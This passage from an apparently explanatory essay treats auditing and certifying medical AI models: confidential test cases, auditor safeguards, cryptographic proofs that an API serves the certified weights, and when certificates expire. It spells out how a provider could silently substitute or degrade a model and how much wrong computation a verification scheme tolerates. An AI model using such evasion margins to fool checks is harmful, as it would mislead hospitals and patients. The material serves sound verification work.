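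An item holder can publish harmless questions after retiring them, but patient records and hazardous prompts must stay secret, so outsiders need someone to inspect those items for them.

### Letting an auditor see the cases

Financial auditors already read documents the public can't see and publish conclusions about them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want similar auditors for the leading AI companies. Brundage directs AVERI, which promotes this kind of auditing and was one of the two evaluators in the Gemini pilot.

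Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. The first matches the best current practice. They recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. At that level, auditors see more confidential information and rely less on what the company tells them. At the fourth, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues think the third and fourth levels are not yet feasible.

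Their levels describe the audit of a whole company, including its security and its internal use of AI. The hospital makes a much narrower claim, that two particular models differ by less than a set margin on a particular set of cases. An auditor with commitments, a record from the enclave and access to the cases might be able to rule out deception about that claim long before anyone can rule it out for a whole company.

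Here the auditor would have to examine the hospital as well as the developer. The parties could jointly flip coins to choose 60 of the 2,600 cases for the hospital to open. If 5% of the cases were fake or had wrong answers, a sample of 60 would include at least one such case about 95% of the time. The auditor would also compare the public log with the hospital's own records, look for near-copies that the hospital had failed to group, and ask who had seen the cases before the test.

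Brundage and colleagues propose several safeguards for the auditors themselves:

- an accreditation program, with separate endorsements for specialties
- a body that oversees auditors and can revoke their accreditation, modeled on the one for auditors of US public companies
- disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies
- standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor

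For very sensitive material, they suggest that only part of the audit team read it, on site and under a nondisclosure agreement. Boards and some regulators would receive the full report, and the public would receive a redacted one.

An auditor could also leak the cases. The public report could safely state that the hospital followed the agreed procedure, but exact counts belong in the confidential version. A Sable proof would suit this arrangement if the weights were public, because the auditor is allowed to see the prompts anyway.

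### Whether the hospital gets the model that passed

A certificate is of little use to the second hospital if the model it receives is not the one that was certified. If the hospital runs the model on its own machines, it can hash the weight files and compare the result with the hash on the certificate.

A tester who uses the developer's API never sees the weight files. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways a provider could save money without telling customers. It could route requests to a smaller model at busy times, store the weights with fewer bits, skip layers, drop earlier parts of a conversation, shorten the model's reasoning or return a cached answer to a similar question. Many of these leave the original weight files unchanged, so a matching hash wouldn't rule them out.

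An API that runs in an enclave can attest to its software with every session. Statistical audits can detect a crude swap without the provider's help. South and colleagues propose a third check, in which customers challenge individual answers after receiving them, and the provider has to prove that each challenged answer came from weights with the certified hash. If the provider uses a cheaper model for 1% of requests, 300 random challenges give the customer a 95% chance of catching at least one of the substituted answers. At Sable's price, 300 proofs would cost about $19.

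Song's own design checks random parts of the computation behind a response. The provider commits in advance to the weights, number format, hidden system prompt and sampling rule, and runs its usual floating-point software. The check allows for small rounding differences, so the provider doesn't need an integer version.

At the default setting, a provider could do just under half of the computation wrongly on every response and still pass. Song argues that this matters less than it seems because the common ways of saving money make most of the computation wrong. Sending a request to a cheaper model, for example, makes nearly all of it wrong. Lowering the tolerance to 10% would make the proofs take about 6.6 times as much computation. One version of the prover took 450 seconds of GPU time for a model with 0.6 billion parameters, and Song has not yet finished proving that this version hides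 the weights.

### When something changes

The certificate should list everything that could change the model's answers, including the weights, the number format, the software that runs the model, the system prompt and the sampling settings. It should include a hash of each item where possible.

A model needs a new test whenever its weights or system prompt change. A new system prompt leaves the weights' hash the same, but an instruction such as "keep answers short" could make the model leave out the warning that made an answer correct.

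A model inside a sealed enclave can't use live tools such as web search or a drug database, so the certificate covers only the model without them. If a hospital then connects the model to such a database, it is using a system that nobody has tested. The hospital could include a frozen copy of the database in the enclave for the test, but the live version will soon differ from that copy.

Brundage and colleagues recommend that audit findings state the conditions under which they hold and expire automatically when those conditions fail. A certificate could work the same way, with a public page showing whether it is still valid. An expired certificate wouldn't mean the model had become worse. The hospital could keep running the old version until the new one passed.

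Every new test uses more of the privacy budget, so a developer that rewrites its system prompt each week should combine several small changes into one submission.

The developer may also withdraw the approved model. The hospital can still compare later candidates with the replies it saved from the original 2,600 cases. But it will run out of saved replies as it retires those cases, unless it also ran the approved model on spare cases before the withdrawal.
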